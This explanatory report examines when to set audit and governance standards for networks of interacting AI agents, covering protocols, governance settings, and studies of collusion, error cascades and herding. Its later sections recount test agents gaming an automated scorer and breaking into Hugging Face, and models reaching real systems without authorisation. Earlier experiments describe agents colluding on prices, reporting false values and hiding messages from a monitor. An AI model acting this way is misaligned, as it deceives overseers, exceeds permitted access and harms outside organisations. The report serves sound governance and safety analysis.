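# When to set audit and governance standards for networks of interacting AI agents

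## What is a network of AI agents, and what would it mean to audit one?

An AI agent is software, built on a large language model, that carries out a task by repeatedly planning, acting through software tools and observing the results. A network of AI agents, or multi-agent system, consists of two or more agents that can affect each other's information or actions. Companies and individuals now run agents to act on their behalf, and agents with different owners have begun to exchange messages, trade and hand each other work. Some harms arise from these exchanges even when every agent involved passes its own safety tests. This raises the questions of how to audit a network as a whole, and whether companies and governments should write audit standards before these networks spread or after gaining some experience with them.

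### The agent and its loop

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a language model with two layers of software around it. The model produces a plan. The harness, a control program, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold adds specific tools, memory and access to outside services. Reid and colleagues work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and wrote the report for the Australian government's industry department.

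An insurer might use an agent to handle claims for hail-damaged cars. A customer sends photographs and a half-completed form. The model generates a plan (find the policy, check the cover, estimate the cost), and the harness turns the first step into a database query. If the policy number matches nothing, the model changes the plan, and the agent may search by registration plate or write to the customer. A conventional program would follow steps that a programmer had set in advance. The harness can also pause for a person's approval, such as before a payment, and the fewer such pauses, the more autonomy the agent has.

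Reid and colleagues count a system as an AI agent only if it has this loop, which excludes a chatbot that answers one question and stops. Chess engines and self-driving cars also have loops, but each does one narrow job, whereas an agent built on a language model can take on many. Reid and colleagues use "plan" as shorthand for output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and they do not claim that the software has human-like understanding or intent.

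### How agents affect one another

A link between agents is any channel through which one can change what another does. The insurer's intake agent might send a written message to an assessment agent, or the two might only read and write the same claim file. In a market, the link can be a price, which one agent's bid changes and other agents respond to. An auditor who collected only messages would miss how agents influence each other through files and prices, so Reid and colleagues treat the shared medium (the network, file system or marketplace) as something to govern along with the agents. They also count every running copy of an agent separately. If the insurer starts forty copies of its assessment agent after a storm, it has forty agents, each with its own working context but all with the same flaws.

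Two open protocols, or shared rules for messages, standardize these exchanges. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), covers traffic between an agent and its tools. The agent's software sends a request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, and the server that hosts the tool returns a result. In the version released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request is self-contained and identifies the software that sent it.

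Agent2Agent (A2A) covers how one agent delegates work to another. An agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent sends it a message, follows the resulting task through states such as "working" and "completed", and collects the result. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the delegating agent never sees the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

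That opacity is deliberate. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's project page, *Agent2Agent (A2A)*, organisations can connect their agents without revealing the agents' inner workings. Competitors would be unlikely to connect theirs otherwise. But the opacity makes auditing harder, because A2A traffic alone would show an auditor what one agent requested and what came back, and very little about why.

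### Three settings, one insurer

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. This gives three settings.

In the singular setting, one organisation governs every agent. The insurer runs an intake agent, an assessment agent and a payment agent. It writes their objectives and permissions, and can keep all their logs and stop any agent. The setting is still singular if the insurer rents the model from an outside vendor, because under this definition the vendor and insurer jointly deploy one agent.

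The setting becomes federated when the insurer joins an online marketplace where the agents of independent repair shops bid for jobs. Several organisations now share agreed rules, and none governs the whole network. The contractual rules cover obligations, liability and disputes, and the technical rules cover message formats, identity systems and monitoring. The members write the rules together, or a marketplace operator sets them as a condition of entry. Members may want the same outcome, as banks do when they pool signs of fraud, or different ones, as when the insurer wants a cheap repair and the shop wants a profitable one. Reid and colleagues compare the arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries work within one international framework.

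Suppose next that a claim needs a headlamp that no member shop stocks, so the insurer's agent searches the public web. This is the open setting, where no central authority governs the agents. The agent may be unable to establish who owns a seller, what the seller's motives are, or even whether the seller is a person or software. The insurer can limit what its agent is able to do, so that a dishonest seller gains little. Or it can adopt voluntary standards, such as verifiable credentials for agents, and deal with others who have adopted them too. Reid and colleagues judge the infrastructure for this second approach largely immature.

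In the open setting, AI is also writing more of the tools that agents use. Work by the UK's AI Security Institute on MCP servers found that signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An agent that picks a price-comparison tool from a public directory may therefore be relying on something another agent wrote.

An organisation can move from one setting to another just by changing where it deploys an agent, even if the agent's abilities stay the same. The move can also happen unnoticed. If the insurer built its claims form for people and a customer's personal agent fills it in, an agent that the insurer does not govern has joined the system. Reid and colleagues list Allianz's Nemo, which handles simple insurance claims, under federated governance, on the grounds that trusted customers have accepted the company's terms. They also list claims-processing agents under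 the open setting, where a stranger's agent may have written the documents. The setting therefore depends on who connects in each interaction, and one product can operate in more than one setting.

### Standards, evaluations and audits

People often use the following five terms loosely. The repair marketplace shows how they differ.

| Term | Meaning | In the repair marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | An agreed written specification of how to build, measure or manage something; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Members agree to log every bid and acceptance in one format |
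| Evaluation | A test of what a system does under given conditions, whoever runs it | The operator puts fifty agents through a simulated hailstorm and records the prices |
| Audit | An independent check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, based on evidence the auditor can inspect | An outside firm compares a sample of real logs with the logging standard |
| Certification | A formal statement by a recognised body that something meets a standard | That body issues the marketplace a certificate for one year |
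| Regulation | Binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces | A law bars insurers from using uncertified marketplaces |

A company can evaluate its agents without a standard, and a standard can exist for years without anyone auditing against it. A certificate is only as informative as the standard behind it. If that standard covers only single agents, the insurer can't learn from the certificate how fifty bidding agents behave together. MCP and A2A are also standards, but they specify how software connects, so an agent can comply fully with both and still overcharge.

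Reid and colleagues' list of existing standards for AI systems includes ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard on how organisations manage AI), the risk management framework of NIST (the US standards institute), and AIUC-1, which requires a log of the agents' full chain of actions. They use "assurance" to mean work that gives people justified confidence in a system, including audits, evaluations, deliberate attacks by testers and conformance tests.

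To audit the marketplace as a network, the outside firm would need criteria for the whole network, such as that repair prices do not rise together while costs stay flat. It would also need to know which agents took part and on whose behalf, and it would need records that can be matched across companies. This information is harder to get in some settings than in others. The insurer can open its three agents to inspection on its own, but in the marketplace the auditor needs access rights from every member or from the operator. On the open web, nobody can grant access to the whole network.

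### Four practices under strain

Reid and colleagues identify four things organisations already do to govern agents that become harder once agents interact: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation.

Attribution means assigning responsibility for an outcome to the agents that caused it and to their principals, the people or organisations on whose authority they acted. With one agent this is largely record-keeping. But suppose the insurer overpays for a door after the intake agent wrote "dented" where the photograph showed a scratch, the shop's agent quoted for a new panel, and the payment agent approved a sum within its limit. The logs may have gaps, or they may be complete and still leave the decisive step unclear. Better records help in both cases. They do not help when every step was reasonable and the loss came from the combination. Reid and colleagues conclude that such an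 outcome can be attributed only to the participating agents together. In the marketplace, the shop and the insurer also keep separate logs, which cannot be linked unless somebody has built a way to do so.

Authorisation means making sure that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal. Delegation complicates this because an agent that hands on work should hand on only the authority that the work needs. For example, an assessment agent with no power to pay can send a request to the payment agent, which may treat the request as already approved. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and it long predates language models. Reid and colleagues say that agents built on these models are especially prone to it because developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind an instruction. They recommend a fresh check at every sensitive action, partly because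 a manager may withdraw permission during a long negotiation.

Oversight depends on people who can see what agents are doing, understand it and step in. More agents mean more actions to review, and tired reviewers start to approve by reflex. The reasons for a decision may also be scattered across several agents' records, so that a reviewer can read each record but has no single place to follow the whole decision. When the agents belong to different companies, reviewers can't see part of the system.

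Reid and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean establishing that a system is fit for its purpose, both at launch and throughout its life. Because agents that pass individually can fail together, they want the assembled system tested over many rounds of interaction. Such tests are expensive because the number of possible situations multiplies with each added agent, and two runs from the same starting point can end differently. The insurer also cannot copy a repair shop's private agent into its own laboratory, so it has to build imitations or persuade the shop to join a shared test. On the open web, the population of agents keeps changing, so last year's test may describe conditions that no longer exist.

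All four practices require knowing which agent is which and whom each one acts for. This information is meant to come from an agent ID, a verifiable identifier that links an agent to its properties and to a responsible person or organisation.

Some of this is already familiar from human organisations, which have long limited what each employee may do, separated the person who requests a payment from the one who approves it, and checked their suppliers. Many of these controls also suit networks of agents, but those that assume human speed, independent judgement or fear of dismissal work poorly. An error can pass through a chain of agents before anyone reads the first alert, and forty copies of one agent will tend to make the same mistake.

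### Who was using connected agents in mid-2026

Reid and colleagues asked people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents how they were using the technology. Companies mainly ran agents internally for work that staff or software could check, such as coding and research, and put tightly restricted agents in front of customers to process documents or answer routine queries.

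Deliberate coordination between agents was rare. The main exception was coding, where commercial agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Elsewhere, different employees' agents might interact by accident through a shared document or calendar. Customer-service systems sometimes passed a query from a routing agent to a specialist agent, but this was a single handover, often with only one agent active at a time. No company had yet been observed intentionally connecting agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

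Their examples of dealings between companies follow the same pattern. Software from the firm Pactum negotiates with suppliers for Walmart, but the suppliers' negotiators were still human. HappyRobot's agents haggle over freight rates, and their counterparts were largely human too.

Consumers were adopting agents faster. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, let people build agents that checked in for flights and dealt with customer-service systems. Private users need no approval from a risk department, and their agents had started using company services as "customers". Payment firms were preparing for them. In January Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things and lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made the purchase.

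This evidence is thin. The authors thank ten people for the consultations, give no counts of firms or agents for the patterns they describe, and call the result a snapshot of a fast-moving market. Ten conversations can show that a practice exists, but they are weak evidence that it is rare. A company may also not know how often its service agent already talks to someone else's agent.

Larger figures from the same year still don't show how often agents deal with one another. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind them. In July the Model Context Protocol maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits, though downloads don't measure deployments. Their announcement also includes a more direct figure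 from the software company Honeycomb, where agents were making nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries, but this measures agents' use of a tool rather than their dealings with one another.

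## Which harms appear only when agents interact?

Testing agents one at a time can't show what happens when an agent interacts with another that has a different owner, different habits or the same hidden flaw. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies the harms that can result. It excludes any risk that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system.

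### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The classification depends on whether people want the agents to cooperate, and on whether the agents have the same objective.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but their actions don't fit together. Two of the insurer's agents might each leave a customer's call for the other to return, so neither returns it.

Conflict here covers any case where agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. For example, the insurer's agent and a repair shop's agent might haggle for three weeks over a bumper, although both companies would have gained from settling on the first day.

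Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as repair shops' agents keeping prices up together at the insurer's expense.

Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination between two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes before this training and in 31 of 40 after it. Each model had learned a sensible rule and would have passed a test on its own country's rules. The researchers created the mismatch deliberately, so the experiment shows how such a failure happens but does not measure how often it would happen on real roads.

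As an example of conflict, they cite GovSim, a benchmark in which language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all do. Among 15 models, even the most advanced prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more too.

Better models may not prevent all of these harms. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and predicting each other's actions. But conflict and collusion come from the agents' objectives, so they could get worse as agents become more capable of pursuing those objectives.

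The same report lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Hammond and colleagues note that the factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent has information that another lacks, so a good deal falls through or one agent misleads the other |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents, or in who connects to whom, changes the behaviour of the whole group |
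| Selection pressures | Training or customer choice favours agents with undesirable habits, such as ruthless bargaining |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises and so miss gains from cooperation, or they make threats that lock them in |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a system with abilities or goals that none of them had alone |
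| Multi-agent security | Connections give attackers new routes, for instance through a malicious message that one agent passes to the next |

### How agents can keep prices high

Pricing agents can collude without anyone asking them to. Suppose three repair shops offer an identical job that costs each of them $10, and the customer always takes the lowest price. If all three charge $15, they share the sale and earn about $1.67 each. A shop that cuts its price to $14 wins the whole sale and earns $4, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to $10, it earns nothing from then on. Over ten jobs, a shop makes about $16.70 by staying at $15 and $4 by undercutting. Software that maximises total profit and takes past prices into account can therefore settle on the high price. An auditor who examined any one of the three agents would find it doing its assigned job.

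Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested language-model agents in a market with these rules. Three sellers with a cost of 10 posted prices for ten rounds, and each could also broadcast a short message to the others. No prompt mentioned coordination or joint pricing. The researchers used three sets of prompts and ran each set five times:

- The baseline prompts gave the rules and the goal of maximising total profit. One run of five ended in collusion.
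- A second set added advice to value long-term returns. None of the five runs did.
- A third set also gave the agents a patient, reward-seeking persona. Three of the five runs did.

These counts are too small to establish that the persona caused the difference. Across the second and third sets, three of ten runs were collusive. If the prompts had no effect, all three would be in the persona group by chance one time in twelve.

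Huang and colleagues also measured collusion more loosely than they defined it. They define it as profits above the competitive level, sustained by responses that make undercutting unprofitable, but they counted a run as collusive if prices rose gradually or stayed at 15 or more. They didn't check whether the sellers would have punished one that cut its price. They call the behaviour "tacit", which usually means collusion without communication, although these sellers could exchange messages. The experiment makes it plausible that prices can rise without an instruction to collude, but the counts can't be used to estimate the rate of collusion in real markets.

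Many German petrol stations adopted software from 2017 onwards that adjusted prices using past prices, the weather and information about competitors. Hammond and colleagues summarise a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 9% where a station had competitors, and by 28% where there were exactly two stations. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted to collude. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from margins rather than a record of an agreement. This form of collusion is hard to prove because the programs may never have exchanged a message that an investigator could find.

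Even when agents do exchange messages, reading them may not be enough. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers instructed one model to hide a message in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored the exchange. GPT-4, released in 2023, avoided detection 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. Warning agents against bad behavior is not reliable either. Huang and colleagues report that agents could continue exploitative strategies after warnings against collusion or unfairness, as long as the strategies still benefited them and nothing in the environment prevented them.

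Some alliances between agents are harder to judge. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents (A, B and C) competed for 20 hours of cheap computing time. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and an agent that finished a stage could promote one other agent to the front of the queue. A promoted another agent after its first stage in four of six trials, and it never promoted B. One log recorded the reason for promoting C as "Creating an ally". When promotions were free, A and C tended to use all 20 cheap hours between them, and B couldn't afford to finish.

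Huang and colleagues count this as a failure, and it was one for B. But the alliance finished two jobs, and their figures for prices and budgets imply that the ordinary queue would have finished none, because it would have spent 18 cheap hours on three first stages and left nobody able to afford the second. An auditor would need to know before the test whether the operator cared more about equal access or finished work, since that determines whether the result was a harm.

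### How one error becomes many

The error in the insurer's overpriced door repair began when the intake agent wrote "dented" for a scratch. If the later agents received that word but not the photograph, they handled their inputs correctly. The intake agent's output was a guess, but the first handover left out the uncertainty.

Part of this effect comes from errors compounding. If each agent in a chain handles 98% of cases correctly and nobody catches the errors, a chain of twenty gets about 67% right. A developer could predict that from the agents' individual test scores.

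Branching networks are harder to predict. Suppose ten agents read each output, and each has an 8% chance of accepting an error and passing it on. Each error then leads to 0.8 more on average, and the cascade dies out after about five errors, including the first. If the chance is 12%, each error leads to 1.2 more on average, and the cascade can grow until it has reached much of the network. The two kinds of agent would look similar if tested individually, since they stop 92% and 88% of errors.

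Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a threshold of this kind for a fleet of connected agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the paper gives only their own views. The threshold depends on how the agents connect, so dividing a fleet into separate segments can contain an outbreak. They add that if agents can spread a fault just by persuading each other through messages, cutting the technical links is not enough to stop it.

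Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that agents are poor at stopping such errors. In one, a simulated drone with a full map passed targets and their values to a second drone that had no map. Both were instructed to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. Over eight runs, 72 of the 128 values the first drone reported were false, and every run contained false reports. The second drone had no way to check them. A tester could have caught the false reporting without a network, by giving the first drone a scripted partner, but the damage comes from another agent acting on the false values.

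Adding agents to review the work may not help much if they all defer to the same source. When Huang and colleagues marked one agent as an authority, the agents after it consistently dropped plans that met the required standard and adopted the authority's position.

### Why a shared model changes the worst day

Agents can also fail together without exchanging anything, if they all depend on the same model. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day, and the failures are independent, about 10 fail each day. If one shared trigger, such as a faulty model update, causes all the failures, the average is still 10 a day, but all 1,000 agents fail on 1% of days and none fail on the rest.

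| | Independent failures | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Most days | Between 4 and 16 failures | No failures |
| Average over the worst 1% of days | About 19 failures | 1,000 failures |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail on a given day | Effectively zero | 1% |
| Chance that a 30-day trial shows no failures | Effectively zero | 74% |

An operator with enough staff to cover 30 failed agents would almost never run short if the agents failed independently, but would lose the entire service three or four times a year with the shared trigger. Yet a month's trial of the fleet with the shared trigger would probably show no failures, making it look safer than the independent fleet.

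Backup agents also lose much of their value when errors share a cause. Suppose three agents check each claim and the majority decides. If each agent is wrong on 1% of claims and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of claims. If all their errors come from one shared cause, the majority is wrong on 1% of claims, so the two extra agents the insurer paid for don't reduce the error rate.

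Real fleets will fall between these extremes. For n agents that each fail with probability p, and a correlation ρ between the failures of any two, the variance of the daily count is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With no correlation, the count averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 3. A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 10. As the fleet grows, the standard deviation of the share of agents that fail approaches the square root of ρp(1 − p), about one percentage point here, whereas without correlation it would shrink towards zero.

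Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion in a more general mathematical model. They treat a shared AI model as a common exposure, a risk that all the agents carry at once, and prove that it keeps losses on the worst days from falling below a certain level, however large the fleet becomes. A shared model also attracts attackers, because one successful method can work against every agent built on it. Nagaraj and Lee's parameters are illustrative, and they call fitting those parameters to real deployments the central open problem. The mathematics alone cannot establish the size of the danger, which depends on how often agents built on one model fail together. Different prompts, tools and data could make their failures less alike.

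### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Herding can also make many agents move together. An investor herds by ignoring private information and copying others, which can push prices far from an asset's value. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models do this.

Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, replacing its 32 London finance professionals with AI agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Traders dealt in an asset worth either 0 or 100. In each round, they saw the earlier trades and stated what they would do if they received a good private signal or a bad one. The signal was right 70% of the time.

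In one version of the game, the price fully reflected the earlier trades, so the best choice was always to follow the private signal. The AI agents did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price reacted slowly, so copying earlier traders could be profitable. The agents followed their signals in 97% of these decisions and the professionals in 51%. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI in investing could therefore lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding.

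The agents' written reasoning is less reassuring. It shows that they avoided following the crowd partly because they overlooked what its trades revealed. In nearly two thirds of decisions, they valued the asset from their private signal alone and ignored the trading history. In one round, earlier sales had driven the price down to 15.52, but an agent with a bad signal still bought because it valued the asset at 30. Under the rules of the game, a trader who considered both the price and the signal would have valued it at about 7.

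The pattern also changed with the instructions. When Hansen and Lee reran the slow-price version and told the agents when herding was the profitable choice, the agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A trading firm would have an obvious reason to tune its agents to herd when herding is profitable.

A further variation connects herding to the shared-model problem. Hansen and Lee changed the signals from white for good and blue for bad to red for good and green for bad, which goes against the usual associations. The instructions stated the new meanings clearly. The Claude 3.5 agents still got every decision wrong, selling on good signals and buying on bad ones. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four models, was largely unaffected. The Claude 3.5 agents failed together because they had the same flaw, not because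 they copied each other, so a low rate of herding doesn't guarantee that agents will act independently.

Results from other market simulations also conflict. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language-model traders usually kept prices close to an asset's underlying value and seldom reproduced the booms and crashes common in experiments with people. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports more human-like behaviour, with trading volume rising as the agents' beliefs diverged, much as theories of human markets predict.

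*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for such differences. In its simulations, AI investors decided whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Investors that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method, coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language-model investors held more varied beliefs, which made them less coordinated and harder to predict. The results therefore depend heavily on the type of AI, the game and the prompt. Hansen and Lee's models also date from 2025 or earlier. Regulators can't conclude from these studies whether AI traders will calm or destabilise markets.

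### How many harmful agents does it take?

An open network will also contain some agents that someone built or hijacked to do harm. In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market to test how many such agents it can absorb. Between 100 and 2,000 agents exchanged messages over a social network and traded for 30 days. In the main scenario, the harmful agents ran a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up an asset to sell it at an inflated price. The researchers counted the market as collapsed if harmful messages spread widely while either prices were severely distorted or trading became very difficult.

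Collapse was rare when few agents were harmful, but became common as the harmful share rose over a narrow range. With 100 agents, the chance of collapse reached 50% when 4.7% were harmful, or about 5 agents. With 2,000 agents, it reached 50% when 2.2% were harmful, or 44 agents. Larger markets could therefore withstand more harmful agents, but only if those agents made up a smaller share of the market. When Zhang and colleagues kept the number of harmful agents fixed, doubling the market's size reduced the severity of the damage by roughly 40%.

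This matters for any rule that sets an acceptable percentage of harmful agents. In the simulation, a marketplace whose entry checks let through 3% harmful agents would probably survive with 100 members and collapse with 2,000. A limit that worked in a pilot could fail as the marketplace grows, even if the checks remained just as effective.

Doubling the average number of links per agent lowered the 50% point by 1.7 percentage points, but making agents conform more strongly to social information had no clear effect. The simple cascade calculation above does not predict this difference, because in it extra readers and more trusting readers have the same effect.

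There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to real markets. Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-offs for collapse and say they aren't meant as regulatory thresholds. The results also varied widely with the type of manipulation. When harmful agents with large audiences promoted assets, the market collapsed at between 0.3% and 1%. With fake orders it took 10% to 15%, and with sham trades the market didn't collapse even at 12%, the highest share tested for that tactic.

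Most of the simulated agents also followed fixed rules, and language models controlled only a small number. When Zhang and colleagues removed the language models altogether, the pattern persisted, and the 50% point fell from 4.75% at 100 agents to 3% at 1,000, although the exact rate of decline was uncertain. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to depend on the quirks of one model. But because most of the agents followed fixed rules, the simulation is weak evidence about how a population made up entirely of language-model agents would respond to manipulation.

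### What has happened outside simulations

Hammond and colleagues present 13 case studies, three historical and ten experimental. The historical ones concern the German petrol stations, the "flash crash" of 2010 and automated systems for nuclear retaliation. None of these three involved agents built on language models.

Price collusion by software has the best field evidence. Besides the petrol stations, Hammond and colleagues cite a study that documented algorithmic collusion on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands. The collusion was over the "buy box", the offer a product page displays most prominently.

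Runaway feedback has also occurred in real markets. In the flash crash, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to fast-moving prices. In a smaller but clearer case from 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept responding to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for about $24 million. Suppose one program always charges 1.3 times its rival's price, while the rival charges 0.99 times the first one's. Each round raises the price by nearly 29%, and a $50 book passes $24 million after 52 rounds. Either rule could work well against a seller with a stable price.

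Language-model agents have coordinated harmful actions outside a simulation at least once. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The attack came out of a security test and differs from the market harms that most of the experiments examine.

None of these studies documents language-model agents colluding on prices in a live market, a harmful minority of such agents bringing down a market, or a shared model causing agents at many companies to fail on the same day. This is only weakly reassuring. Reid and colleagues found that companies still rarely connected agents across organisations in mid-2026, so these harms had few opportunities to occur. Price collusion could also go unnoticed, because customers would see only a higher price.

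## When does a network of agents count as deployed?

A single product usually has a release date, and a rule can require a check before it. The repair marketplace has no such date. Suppose the insurer starts using its assessment agent in March, and a repair shop connects a bidding agent in June. In August, the supplier of the insurer's model replaces it with a newer version under the same name. In September, a customer's personal agent fills in the claims form. Each party knows when its own part went live and could have tested that part first, but nobody launched the combined network, which was different in September from what it had been in June.

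A rule that requires an audit "before deployment" would have to specify which of these dates counts as deployment. It would also have to specify whether a developer's use of agents inside its own laboratory counts, because agents can do harm there too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym. The test measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent must exploit one specified flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and it switches some safeguards off during the test to see the model's full ability.

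According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started a message board on an internal service that the agents shared. More than 50 agents joined within hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these events.

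At first the agents mostly asked each other for help. Later, hundreds worked together on ways to fool the test's automated scorer, and some assigned tasks to others. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, as the agents searched for clues to how the scorer operated. About 700 took part. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

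METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For instance, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but gave the others information. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this division of labour, though it might have revealed the tendency to cheat.

The counts are more reliable than the explanation of why the agents acted as they did. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those AI readers made errors that the team sometimes took a while to catch.

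OpenAI's own timeline starts two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, partly with information from such notes; an internal team notices notes and disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test run whose agents are using a message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
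| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the shared service offline and adds restrictions |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, links it to Hugging Face and discloses the incident |

### What the timeline implies

An audit duty tied to public release would never have applied to most of this network. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public with safeguards that were missing in the test. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes the year's incidents as happening before the systems reached customers. That is true of the test set-ups but not of every model used in them.

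An audit at release would also have examined a system that behaves differently from the internal version. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the software and instructions that accompany its public products made models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is OpenAI's estimate of its own safeguards, and METR's investigation did not cover it. Even if the estimate is accurate, safeguards on the public version don't protect outside companies from attacks by the internal version.

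OpenAI was running a pre-release test when the July attack happened, so requiring more such tests would not by itself have helped either. Biometric Update reported that 22 leaders called in September for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators. The July attack suggests that such a rule also needs to cover the conditions of the test.

It is hard to say when a network starts, even inside the laboratory. An auditor could treat the May notes and the July message board as separate networks because they came from different runs. But OpenAI trained the research model while the notes were circulating, and it believes this training reinforced the use of improvised channels. If so, an audit that began with the July test would have started after the agents had acquired the habit.

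Staff had relevant information in time. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and responders connected it to the message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not then know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several missed warnings. Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was, and OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Still, if a rule had made unplanned communication between agents a reason to pause, the on-call staff could have applied it.

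### Other incidents during tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and three organisations were affected in total. The earliest case dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found it.

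These were single-agent failures. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, but Anthropic describes no messages or shared work between them. The failures matter for networks because a company cannot report that its agents are connected to the internet if it believes they aren't. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet connection, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment, knew that they had one.

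The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one security challenge in July. Ten of those runs included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, most of them from one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code.

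In one part of the incident, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used this material. The agents didn't need to run at the same time to form a network, and AISI had not decided to connect them. An auditor who checked only which agents were running together could miss such a link.

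AISI's share of bad runs was 8%, and Anthropic's was about 1 in 23,500. These rates aren't a fair comparison of the models' safety, because AISI ran one difficult challenge with internet access, while Anthropic searched a large collection of varied tests for one type of incident.

### Moltbook, a network that formed in public

Moltbook, the social network for agents, opened to the public before researchers studied it. Most of its agents ran on their owners' computers through the OpenClaw framework. Moltbook's operator controlled the forum, but no central authority governed the agents.

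*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) dates the forum's opening to 28 January and reports more than 150,000 registrations within 72 hours. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 days of the forum's public data and reports about 200 active agents per day at the start and over 15,000 in early February. An audit on opening day would have covered less than a fiftieth as many active agents as one about a week later.

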